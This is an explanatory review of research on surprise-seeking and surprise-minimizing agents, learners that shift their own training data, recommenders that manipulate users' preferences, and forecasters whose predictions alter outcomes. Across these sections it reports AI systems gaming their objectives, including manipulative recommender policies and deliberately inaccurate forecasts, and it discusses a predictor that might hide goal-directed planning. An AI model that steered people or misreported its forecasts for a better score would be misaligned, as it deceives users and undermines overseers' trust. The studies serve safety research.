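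In Butterflies, the look-ahead term canceled the penalty in about 70% of training batches. The agent caught butterflies mainly for novelty, because each catch made the whole grid count as unfamiliar again. Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME without the look-ahead term and with one network instead of five, but not without the penalty. They acknowledge that showing whether the agent avoids noise would require an environment with persistent noise. They also left a direct comparison with S-Adapt and MOSS for later work.

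One of PRIME's mathematical guarantees holds exactly. During each 1,000-step window between reward updates, the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with one correct set of action values. The claim that calming behavior takes over once a region has become familiar is weaker, because it depends on the networks converging in a way that Furutanpey and Dustdar assume but don't prove.

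### Rewards that pass over the most informative action

Agents that avoid the dark room by seeking surprise or information do not necessarily explore well. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) worked out mathematically which behavior would maximize each of several intrinsic rewards. Their main example is a machine with buttons, a display, and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice to inspect the machine or play with it. If it inspects, it learns whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off. Playing doesn't reveal this, but the display stays on and responds to the buttons with digits and random colors. The agent can observe the alarm either way.

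Viteri and colleagues compare the choices by what the agent could reconstruct from its records. Inspecting is strictly more informative because it reveals the rule by which the display works, so the agent can simulate everything it would have seen while playing. If the agent plays instead, it can't work out what it would have learned by inspecting, since any period of silence is consistent with a later alarm.

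Several common rewards favor playing anyway:

- A bonus for rarely seen observations favors playing whenever the reward counts at least the first 64 steps, because the active display keeps showing all its symbols.
- A reward for surprise favors playing however heavily the agent discounts the future. The first observation carries 2 bits of surprise either way, but afterward the active display adds 1 bit with every update and the blank one adds nothing.
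- Empowerment, the reward for influence over future observations, favors playing because pressing a button changes the digit on an active display.

Rewarding the agent for information gained about the world leads it to inspect if later rewards count for less. Without discounting, inspecting and playing both earn 2 bits in total, because an agent that plays and watches forever also becomes almost certain about the alarm on average, and the total doesn't depend on how soon it learns.

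Some rewards for learning also fail because they measure how far the agent's beliefs move. Suppose the world has four unknown bits, and the agent can either learn all four at once or learn three of them one at a time. One such reward adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875. Learning a single bit earns 1, so learning three in sequence earns 3, and the agent earns more even though it never learns the fourth. Information gain ranks the two options correctly, with 4 bits for the first and 3 for the second.

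Viteri and colleagues didn't analyze surprise minimization, but reversing the reward for surprise reverses the agent's preference. An agent that minimizes surprise under the same forecasts would inspect the machine, because that turns off the random display. This is a coincidence of the design, since the same agent would skip the inspection if inspecting turned the display on and playing turned it off. Both terms of PRIME's theoretical reward favor inspecting in the original example, although the count-based bonus used in the experiments might not.

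They also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each of them some probability, undiscounted information gain always ranks a more informative policy above a less informative one. All these results concern the best possible policy for each reward, and a trained agent may behave differently.

Experiments with trained agents also show no single reward to be clearly best. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents driven only by empowerment explored poorly, while combinations of empowerment and information gain generally did at least as well as either alone. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards in a common type of agent that learns a model of its world. Curiosity rewards, such as those for prediction error, gave the best results overall, but no reward was best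 in every environment. Plain prediction error did especially well in Craftax, a game about gathering resources and crafting tools, although the alarm example shows that such a reward can fail badly.

### What decides whether an agent settles in the dark room

The outcome depends partly on what the agent can change and what it can see. An agent can clear falling Tetris pieces but can't stop the traffic in Freeway. In Fickinger and colleagues' four-room environment, the SMiRL agent could escape the flashing lights by facing a wall.

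Locking a door, like building a shelter, is worthwhile only if enough of the episode remains. Turn length matters in a similar way in Adversarial Surprise, because the Explore policy can gain by leaving the agent in the noise if the Control policy has too few steps to reach a quiet place. Fickinger and colleagues found that turns of 8 to 16 steps worked best in their grid rooms.

An added drive to explore can keep an agent moving in a static world, provided the drive doesn't fade. The surprise maximizer in Hugessen and colleagues' maze resets its record of what is familiar after every episode, so it always has an incentive to explore again, and it continued to reach the goal. PRIME keeps its counts throughout training. Its success rate in the maze peaked at 79% but fell to 4% by the end of training, and Furutanpey and Dustdar report a similar collapse for all the other intrinsic rewards they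 tested. Once the agent had learned the maze, every move was equally predictable, so it had no more incentive to walk to the exit than to stay still.

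## When training on prediction rewards changing the data

A surprise-minimizing agent learns to make its surroundings more predictable because its reward depends on what it experiences. Engineers instead train most predictive AI systems to reduce their error on a set of data, such as written text or records of what people clicked. Like surprise, this error falls either when the system predicts better or when the data become easier to predict. Whether such a system learns to change its data depends on whether training ever reinforces an output because it made later data easier to predict.

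### Credit for easier data

Training rewards the SMiRL agent for actions that make its later observations more predictable. Its policy learns from the total reward of an episode, so if locking a door makes the next fifty steps more predictable, training makes the agent more likely to lock doors. A model that learns from a fixed dataset gets no such reward, because its outputs cannot change the data.

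Other systems do affect the data they learn from. Suppose a news site retrains its recommender every week on the latest clicks. Readers can click only on what the recommender showed them, so last week's recommendations partly determine this week's data. But each update only adjusts the model to better predict clicks that have already happened. The model may make readers more predictable by accident, but training doesn't reward it for this because the update doesn't measure how earlier recommendations affected them.

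A model gets credit for changing its data when someone compares whole systems over time. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90% of clicks by one group of 100 readers and 50% of clicks by another group of 100, for an overall accuracy of 70%. If the second group stops visiting, accuracy rises to 90%, although the model has learned nothing. Weekly retraining does not reward the model for losing those readers. But if the company runs several versions for a month and keeps the most accurate, it will favor a version that drove them away.

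| System | Can its outputs change later data? | Does training give it credit for that? |
|---|---|---|
| SMiRL agent | Yes | Yes, through the total reward of the episode |
| Model trained on a fixed dataset | No | No |
| Model retrained on data it has influenced | Yes | No, if each update uses only the current error |
| System selected on long-run accuracy | Yes | Yes, through the selection |

### How much a fixed dataset rules out

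AI safety researchers disagree about how much a fixed dataset protects against manipulation. Some worry that a capable model trained to predict accurately would try to get easier data, for instance by persuading its operators to give it files full of zeros.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, does not push a model toward changing its data. Each update only makes the model more likely to predict a word that somebody wrote long before training. If the model output a plea for zeros, training would make that output less likely, because it would be a bad prediction of the real text. No later benefit could make up for this, because the files and their order do not change.

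A program might still lower its recorded error by interfering with the computer it runs on. Rowhammer, for example, is an attack that flips bits in a memory chip by rapidly accessing neighboring ones. If certain parameter values happened to trigger it and the corrupted memory lowered the recorded error, training by trial and error would keep those values. Gradient descent normally gets its updates from backpropagation, which calculates the slope of the error from the formula the programmers wrote. That formula doesn't include corrupted memory, so gradient descent might reach such values by chance, but it would not adjust them to exploit the effect further.

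*How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the processing of later words uses internal results from earlier ones. Even when the text is fixed, training therefore adjusts the processing at each word partly to help predict the words that follow. This prepares the model for later words but does not change the text.

The protection weakens if the model's answers determine what it is trained on next. Suppose engineers ask a model to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on papers about whichever material it names. If papers on pyrite are confusing and papers on hematite are clear, a model that judges each answer by how plausible the whole continuation seems might choose hematite because its papers are easier to predict. But the confusing papers are no evidence against the answer "pyrite", because papers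 on pyrite are certain to follow that answer. A model with consistent probabilities would not make this mistake, and further training would tend to correct it. But models rely on imperfect shortcuts, and it is hard to guarantee that none of them would ever have this effect.

A more basic objection is that training on a loss doesn't determine what the trained model will do. Many different internal procedures can reach the same low error, and one of them might be a planner that predicts well because doing so serves its own goals. Optimists reply that predicting existing text doesn't require acting on the world, so a model without that kind of planning would be simpler and training would be more likely to find it. Pessimists answer that predicting what people write already requires a good model of how people plan, so a model that does this may need little more to plan for itself. Both arguments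 are informal. The argument from fixed data therefore rules out a steady pressure toward manipulation, but not every model that might manipulate.

### A deliberately wrong prediction

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested what makes a learner start changing its own data. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own outputs. The change can be desirable, as when a collision-warning system prevents the crashes it predicts.

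"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines an incentive to shift the data as present if the shift would improve the learner's score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would behave as though it were absent, even with unlimited capacity and training. It is revealed if the learner would act on it more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. Even when the incentive is hidden, the learner may still shift the data incidentally.

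In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers at every step, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest average loss at the current step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero at the next step. That prediction raises the average loss now but makes the next step's data easier to predict.

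Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A learner that always predicts zero has an average loss of 2 per step. If it predicts 0.6 for the lever instead, its loss on the lever rises from 1 to 1.36, but from the second step on, its loss on the other number falls from 1 to 0. Its total loss is lower after two steps.

Ordinary gradient descent passes the test because it follows the slope of the current loss, which always moves the lever prediction back toward zero. It doesn't take into account the lower loss at the next step.

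Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval of a set number of steps, the algorithm replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. They ranked the learners by their loss on the last step of the interval. A learner whose lever prediction had drifted above 0.5 would tend to do well on that step, and the algorithm would then copy its parameters, including the wrong prediction.

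With this addition, learners in large populations often failed the test, although the loss was the same as before. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusual learner whose behavior improves its later results, and shorter intervals between selection steps create more chances for that learner to be copied.

### Cooperating with a future self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

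| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated at the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current step's reward but subtracts 1 from the next step's. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so future rewards did not count. This should produce a myopic learner, one trained to do well only on the current step, and it should defect.

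Agents trained with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to defect. Adding population-based training often led them to cooperate, even when selection took place after every step, based on a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favored cooperators because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step ago, which raises its current reward.

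For example, suppose one agent in a population of five cooperators starts to defect. It earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so selection replaces a cooperator with a copy of the defector, and the copy also earns 0.5 once. After that, both defectors earn −0.5, and selection replaces them with cooperators.

Two control experiments tested the possible causes separately. In one, a second layer of REINFORCE adjusted the agents to raise their total reward over an interval. The agents cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, as expected if cooperation came from counting later rewards. The other experiment used Q-learning without a second layer. The agent valued each action by averaging the rewards that had followed it, and 10 of 30 runs settled into mostly cooperating.

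The Q-learning agent's averages are misleading because it usually repeats its last action. They come mainly from streaks of the same action, which earn 0 per step for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. When an occasional defection makes defecting look better, the agent switches to it, its rewards fall, and it switches back. In the runs that failed, the estimates for both actions hovered around −0.07.

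This failure appeared only when the researchers fixed the first state as cooperation and gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row. Without that setup, the agent always learned to defect. Once the failure began, it persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore does not by itself guarantee a myopic learner.

### Swapping environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which stops learners from benefiting from their own earlier cooperation. It runs one copy of the environment per learner and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the higher reward, which helps a competitor in the ranking.

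In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning run that used it produced mostly cooperative behavior. It was less effective for populations of ten with selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

The next experiment used a more realistic setting, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, and the recommender predicts which article they will click and puts an article in the top position. Seeing that article makes users of this type more interested in similar ones. It also changes how likely they are to return, depending on how much it interests them. The recommender can therefore change both who visits (covariate shift) and what a given type of user clicks (concept shift).

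Krueger and colleagues built both shifts into the simulation, so the shifts happen under any training method. The experiment tested whether selection would increase them. They ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and selected for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, accuracy rose sooner, the audience and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

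More accurate recommenders might change users more simply because they show people what they like, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the shifts at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with less shift than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above 60%. This suggests that selection favored recommenders that changed their users, but only once the recommenders predicted well enough to benefit. The results also depended on the user types being about equally common at the start and on the audience changing faster than individual interests.

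Context swapping did not work in the recommender. Each copy of the environment developed its own audience, so a recommender that suited one copy could do badly in the next. Swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no selection, and it made no significant difference to the shift when there was selection. Swapping would face the same problem on a real platform, since two groups of users are never exactly alike.

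### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

The AI researcher Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms designed to maximize clicks were already learning to change users' preferences to make the users more predictable. He thinks this favors extreme political views, because people who hold them are easier to predict. Franklin (2022) made a similar claim in a presentation on AI and preferences, adding that the changes are often unintended.

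A recommender can get more clicks when a reader's choices are more predictable. If a reader is equally likely to want politics or sport, a recommender that can show only one article will get a click at most half the time. If the reader comes to want politics 90% of the time, it can get a click 90% of the time, and the entropy of the reader's choice falls from 1 bit to 0.47. But a reader who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable, and would earn a system the highest possible reward if it were trained only for predictability, but none if it were trained for clicks.

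Russell's explanation also depends on how the platform trains its recommender. A system trained only to get the next click isn't rewarded for changing the user, but one trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement is. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes platforms as traditionally myopic but increasingly interested in long-term engagement.

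Carroll and colleagues simulated both types of recommender. They represented each user's tastes as a direction that started near 130 degrees, and made users' choices less random when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees. Users who choose less randomly are easier to satisfy, so a recommender could increase engagement by shifting tastes toward those regions. The recommender trained for the long term shifted them strongly into one region and reached an engagement score of 7.49. The myopic recommender shifted them in a similar way but less strongly, and scored 5.71.

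The ranking reversed when Carroll and colleagues judged the recommended items by the users' original tastes. The long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one scored 1.99. They then penalized the long-term recommender for moving users away from their original tastes and from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21.

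This shows that an incentive to make users predictable can affect what a recommender learns. It is not evidence that real people respond the same way, because the researchers wrote the rules for how users change and chose conditions in which the incentive would take effect. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation occurs in practice.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated political polarization in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing among left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. Some research suggests that exposure to opposing views can strengthen the views people already hold, so in the simulation, seeing an article from the other side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

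A recommender trained by Q-learning developed a three-stage strategy. It first worked out which side a user was on, then mostly showed articles from the opposite side, although these got few clicks. In the second half of the episode, it switched to articles from the user's own side and got the extra clicks. It didn't do this with centrist users, whose behavior it could not change in this way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans separate such exploitation from accidental influence by asking whether the same training would have produced a different policy if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. This is close to asking whether the training gave credit for changing the user.

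The manipulation brought little advantage. A simple rule earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then always using the most successful one. Yet repeated training kept producing the manipulative policy.

The strategy also didn't necessarily make people much easier to predict. Strongly partisan users start with a 0.4 probability of clicking on an article from their own side, which gives each response an entropy of 0.97 bits. Even if that probability rises to the simulation's maximum of 0.75, nearly doubling the number of clicks, the entropy falls only to 0.81 bits.

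Neither simulation lets users respond by visiting less. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher, 2025) models users who can limit the drift in their opinions by consuming less. A platform that earns more when people consume more would then earn less if it shifted their opinions too far.

### Evidence from real users

One reader of Russell's book questioned his claim in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. The reader accepted that a sophisticated enough system would change preferences but doubted that current ones did. They argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from it might be lost in the noise or be small compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. They added that introducing someone to a new YouTube channel can make their later clicks more predictable without changing what they want. Someone replied that Facebook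 had experimented with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications, but it was unclear whether a myopic method would have worked as well.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports a later randomized experiment that compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a reverse-chronological feed. The ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, and users said these posts made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm selected. This is good evidence that engagement ranking can affect people in ways they wouldn't choose. Becoming angrier doesn't necessarily make a person's next click easier to predict, though.

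*Temporal and Content Coupling Analysis of Social Media User Behavior* (2026) tried to separate people's habits from the algorithm's influence by comparing real users with bots that were active four times a day throughout September 2023 and clicked at random. Based on the comparison, the researchers attributed a skewed pattern in real users' clicks to people's own interests rather than the recommendation algorithm. But randomly clicking bots have no interests for a recommender to change, so the experiment can't rule out a gradual influence on people.

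A direct test would need a measure of predictability. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews methods that use the entropy of a person's choices to calculate an upper limit on how often any algorithm could guess the next one. The traditional approach uses Fano's inequality, which gives the limit Π for a choice among N items with entropy H:

H = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

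If the entropy is 2 bits, the limit rises from 50% for 5 items to about 72% for 17. Recommender systems may have hundreds of millions of items, and users continually find new ones. According to the review, the traditional calculation systematically overestimates the limit in such systems, and researchers have developed corrected versions.

Even with a good measure, researchers would need to separate changes in the person from changes in what the person sees. Someone whose feed contains only football will click on football predictably, whether or not their interests have changed. A platform could randomly assign users to a myopic or a long-term recommender for several months, then show both groups the same varied selection of articles and compare how predictable their choices are.

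## Forecasts that alter the outcome they forecast

In the tests by Krueger and colleagues, a learner had to accept a worse score at one step to get easier data at the next, so a myopic learner had nothing to gain from influencing its data. If a forecast affects the outcome it is scored against, however, even a myopic learner can gain from influence, because the benefit comes in the current score.

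### A forecast that can start a bank run

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and some depositors withdraw their money when p is high. As an illustration, let the true chance of a run be

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

The only accurate announcement is 0.5, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. It is a fixed point, a prediction that is accurate given its own effect on the outcome.

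The forecaster's score here is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, which is the negative of its surprise. If it gives an event probability p, and the event then has probability f(p) of happening, its expected score is f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p).

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.30 | −0.665 |
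| 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.689 |
| 0.83 | 0.70 | −0.665 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.957 |

The honest forecast scores lower than nearby forecasts, and announcements of about 0.83 and 0.17 score highest. Announcing 0.83 raises the chance of a run to 0.70, which makes the outcome less uncertain and adds 0.08 to the score. The gap between 0.83 and 0.70 subtracts 0.05, leaving a gain of about 0.03. The forecaster gains just as much by announcing 0.17, which lowers the chance of a run to 0.30, because a 30% chance leaves the outcome as uncertain as a 70% chance.

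Squared error makes the problem worse here. The honest forecast has an expected error of 0.25. Announcing 0 or 1 lowers the expected error to 0.20, even though the true chance is then 20% or 80%, respectively.

### Stable predictions and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced the standard framework for performative predictions, which influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant may default might charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If θ stands for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, its performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

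PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Because θ appears both in the loss and in the distribution, a model can lower this risk in two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call them learning and steering in a survey that shares its main title, *Performative Prediction*, with the 2020 paper. Learning fits the model to the current data, and steering moves the data to where the loss is smaller. A SMiRL agent can reduce its surprise in the same two ways.

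A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. In the bank-run illustration, 0.5 is stable, while 0.17 and 0.83 are optimal.

The stable forecast and the optimal forecast can differ even when a forecast has little influence. In one case of a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, a forecast p changes the chance of heads to 0.6 + 0.2(p − 0.5). The stable forecast is 0.625, which equals the chance of heads it produces. The optimal forecast under squared error is 0.667, although it produces a chance of only 0.633.

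As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If both lie between 0 and 1, the curve of outcome against forecast starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. Because the curve is continuous, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast equals the outcome.

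Retraining can often find such a point. Suppose the bank forecaster starts at 0.83 and then always announces the chance that its last announcement produced. It announces 0.70, 0.62, 0.57, approaching 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never converge. Suppose a forecast p of a traffic jam makes drivers avoid the road, so that the true chance of a jam becomes 1 − p. A forecaster that starts at 0.8 will then alternate between 0.8 and 0.2 forever.

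Retraining leads the bank forecaster to an honest forecast because each update treats the latest data as given. Training by trial and error to raise the forecaster's score would also reward it for the announcement's effect on depositors, even with a discount factor of zero, because the effect and the score occur in the same step. Myopia alone therefore doesn't remove the incentive to influence depositors. Training must also hold the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast.

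A forecaster also needs more information to exploit its influence than to be accurate. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that we can check whether a model is stable using only the data it has produced, but to confirm that it is optimal, we would need to know what data every other model would have produced. For example, a forecaster that always announced 0.5 would have no evidence that 0.83 scores better.

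### The limits of scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report what they believe. If S(p, q) is the expected score for reporting p when the forecaster believes q, the rule is strictly proper when S(q, q) > S(p, q) for every p other than q. The log score and squared error (with its sign reversed) are both strictly proper. This definition assumes that the report doesn't change q.

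Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop the assumption that a forecast cannot affect its outcome. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point (a report that is accurate once made) in which an inaccurate report scores higher. They also prove that if the world's response to the report is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point.

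For the log score with two outcomes, we can see why from a condition that any best report between 0 and 1 must satisfy:

f′(p) ln(p/(1 − p)) = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p))

Here f′(p) is how strongly the outcome responds to the forecast. The left side is the gain from pushing the outcome slightly further, and the right side is the loss from being slightly less accurate. For an honest forecast the right side is zero, so the two sides are equal only if the forecast has no influence at that point or is exactly 0.5. The bank-run illustration has an honest forecast at 0.5, but that is a low point between two peaks.

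Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasts of five possible outcomes under the quadratic score, which is equivalent to squared error. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best report in 948 cases. The average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10. Real audiences don't respond like random matrices, so the simulation suggests how serious the problem could be but doesn't show how often it occurs.

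If there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring report as accurate as the designer likes. The rule in the proof makes the stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability, so that the penalty for inaccuracy always outweighs the gain from influence. This is impractical because a model trained this way might learn to predict well only where the stakes are high. With an influence of 0.6 and a maximum error of 0.01, for example, mistakes near a probability of 2/3 would matter more than 1,000 times as much as mistakes near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the stakes must vary exponentially under any rule with this guarantee.

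When a forecaster can influence which of three outcomes occurs, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily accurate forecasts. For small amounts of influence, the smallest limit on error that any rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence.

### Objectives that hold the outcome fixed

Designers can instead change what the forecaster optimizes. Regret is how much better a forecaster could have scored in hindsight, and it depends on what we allow to vary. After an announcement of 0.83, the true chance of a run is 0.70. If we hold that chance fixed, announcing 0.70 would have scored about 0.05 higher, and that difference is the forecaster's regret. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this kind of regret averages to zero in the long run exactly when the prediction errors do.

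The result reverses if regret also takes into account how depositors would have reacted to a different announcement, so that the honest forecast has regret and announcing 0.83 has none. Earlier research that defined regret this way found that learners converged on the best-scoring predictions instead of the accurate ones.

According to Oesterheld and colleagues, a prediction market can also produce nearly accurate forecasts if each trader has a small weight in it. A trader who can barely move the published price has little to gain from that price's effect on the outcome.

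An accurate forecast can still cause harm. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and readers' reactions create three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the forecaster could choose among them, its expected log score would be −0.33 at 0.1 or 0.9 and −0.67 at 0.6. It would therefore have a reason to avoid 0.6, but no reason to prefer a 0.1 chance of a bank run to a 0.9 chance.

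Retraining involves no such choice, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. It moves a forecast that starts just below 0.6 to 0.1, and one that starts just above 0.6 to 0.9. A small difference in the first forecast could determine whether the bank survives, although training never rewarded the forecaster for influencing anyone.

### Valid predictions that explain nothing

The existence proofs of 1954 didn't provide a way to find an accurate public forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that one can always be found efficiently when predictions affect outcomes but not the information the predictions are based on. The method works even when a tiny change in the prediction causes a large change in the outcome. This can happen in schools, for example, if counselors give extra help to every student whose predicted chance of graduating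 falls below a cutoff.

Accuracy here means multicalibration. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and multicalibrated if this also holds within each of many specified groups. Perdomo's method runs an algorithm that corrects its forecasts as outcomes arrive, then makes each new prediction with a randomly chosen version from that run. The remaining error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

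Such predictions can still be useless. Perdomo describes a world in which an event's chance is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise, so no single forecast is exactly right. A forecaster that randomly alternates between 0.5 and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts hardly vary and explain none of the differences in outcomes. Its expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this world. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of only 0.01, because people would bring about the predicted outcome almost every time.

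Perdomo concludes that a good predictor in such settings has to steer the outcome, while Oesterheld and colleagues treat an incentive to steer as a safety problem. Both positions make sense for the cases they address. A school that predicts who will drop out wants its predictions to change what happens. But in Perdomo's example, forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well, so someone has to decide which outcome is better on grounds other than predictive accuracy.

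### Predictions that make an outcome hard to avoid

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask in *Conditioning Predictive Models* what might happen if people used a powerful model trained on past data to predict the future and then acted on its predictions. Because the data were fixed, training gave the model no incentive to exploit the effects of its predictions. But it didn't discourage this either, since no training example showed a prediction failing to affect an outcome it should have affected. The model's behavior in the new situation therefore depends on how it generalizes. Its data probably include people reasoning about the effects of their own forecasts, so it might learn to reason that way too.

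Hubinger and colleagues argue that if the model chooses whichever prediction it expects to be most accurate, it would favor overdetermined outcomes, meaning those that its prediction would make very hard to avoid. For example, if investors trade on its forecasts, it might predict that a stock will fall, causing a sell-off that makes the forecast come true. This can happen even if the model optimizes only the accuracy of its current prediction, not of later ones.

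Hubinger and colleagues worry that very predictable worlds are usually bad ones, since living people are harder to predict than dead ones. The IC2 researchers gave a similar warning about agents that trap or destroy living things. Hubinger and colleagues' argument applies only if models try to maximize their accuracy, and they do not assume that models generally will.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refused to help bring about futures they found terrible, the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that look good to its readers, who may be poor judges of distant and unfamiliar ones. People can also have good reasons to help bring about a predicted outcome they don't want. A shareholder who expects a price to fall is better off selling, even if every shareholder would prefer it to rise.

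One proposed remedy is to ask the model about a world where nobody reads its prediction. People could commit to ignoring the answer whenever a random number generator produces a chosen result, then ask the model to predict what happens in that case. But the answer may be wrong when people do read it. In the earlier example, if the chance of a bank run were 0.3 without any forecast, publishing 0.3 would raise it to 0.38. The model might also predict that other AI systems will work out its answer and act on it, in which case the answer would still influence the outcome.

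Asking a predictor only about the past would prevent a prediction from causing its own outcome, but it would also rule out many of the questions people want answered. Hubinger and colleagues would prefer a consequence-blind predictor, whose predictions don't depend on how making them would affect their chance of being right. They don't know whether ordinary training would produce one, and they think it would be hard to define every kind of influence to exclude.

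### Making predictors compete

A forecaster can also predict what would happen under each action people might take in response to the forecast. If the forecast affects the outcome only through their choice of action, it can't change the outcome once the action is fixed, but it can still affect which action they choose.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. A decision maker wants an event that has a 50% chance of happening under action A and a 25% chance under action B. An honest predictor would lead the decision maker to choose A, for an expected log score of −0.69. If the predictor instead claims that A offers only a 20% chance, the decision maker chooses B, and an honest forecast for B has an expected score of −0.56. The false forecast for A is never scored because the decision maker doesn't try A. Othman and Sandholm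 proved that if the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove a single predictor's incentive to lie in this way.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much it beats the others on the action taken:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ, q) − average of s(pⱼ, q) over the other predictors

Here s is an ordinary proper scoring rule, pᵢ is predictor i's forecast for that action, and q is the true distribution of outcomes. The scores always add up to zero. If the decision maker picks an action that is easy to predict, every predictor's ordinary score rises, but the subtraction cancels the gain.

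In one version, the decision maker believes the most favorable forecast for each action. Suppose one predictor gives A a 20% chance while the other honestly gives it 50%. The decision maker still chooses A, and the dishonest predictor scores −0.22. If both give A 20%, the decision maker chooses B and both score zero. But either predictor could then gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A, so the shared lie is not an equilibrium. Exaggerating B's chances would also fail, because the decision maker would choose B and the honest predictor would outscore the dishonest one.

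Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and all the predictors forecast it honestly. Conversely, any rule that treats outcomes symmetrically and gives this guarantee must be zero-sum, so incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident.

The main theorems assume that every predictor knows the true probabilities. They also give only a weak incentive for honesty about actions nobody takes. A decision maker can strengthen that incentive by sometimes picking at random among acceptable actions. The list of actions must also be detailed. If someone asks only which restaurant to visit, a predictor could still influence what they order there. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search a long list efficiently by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other.

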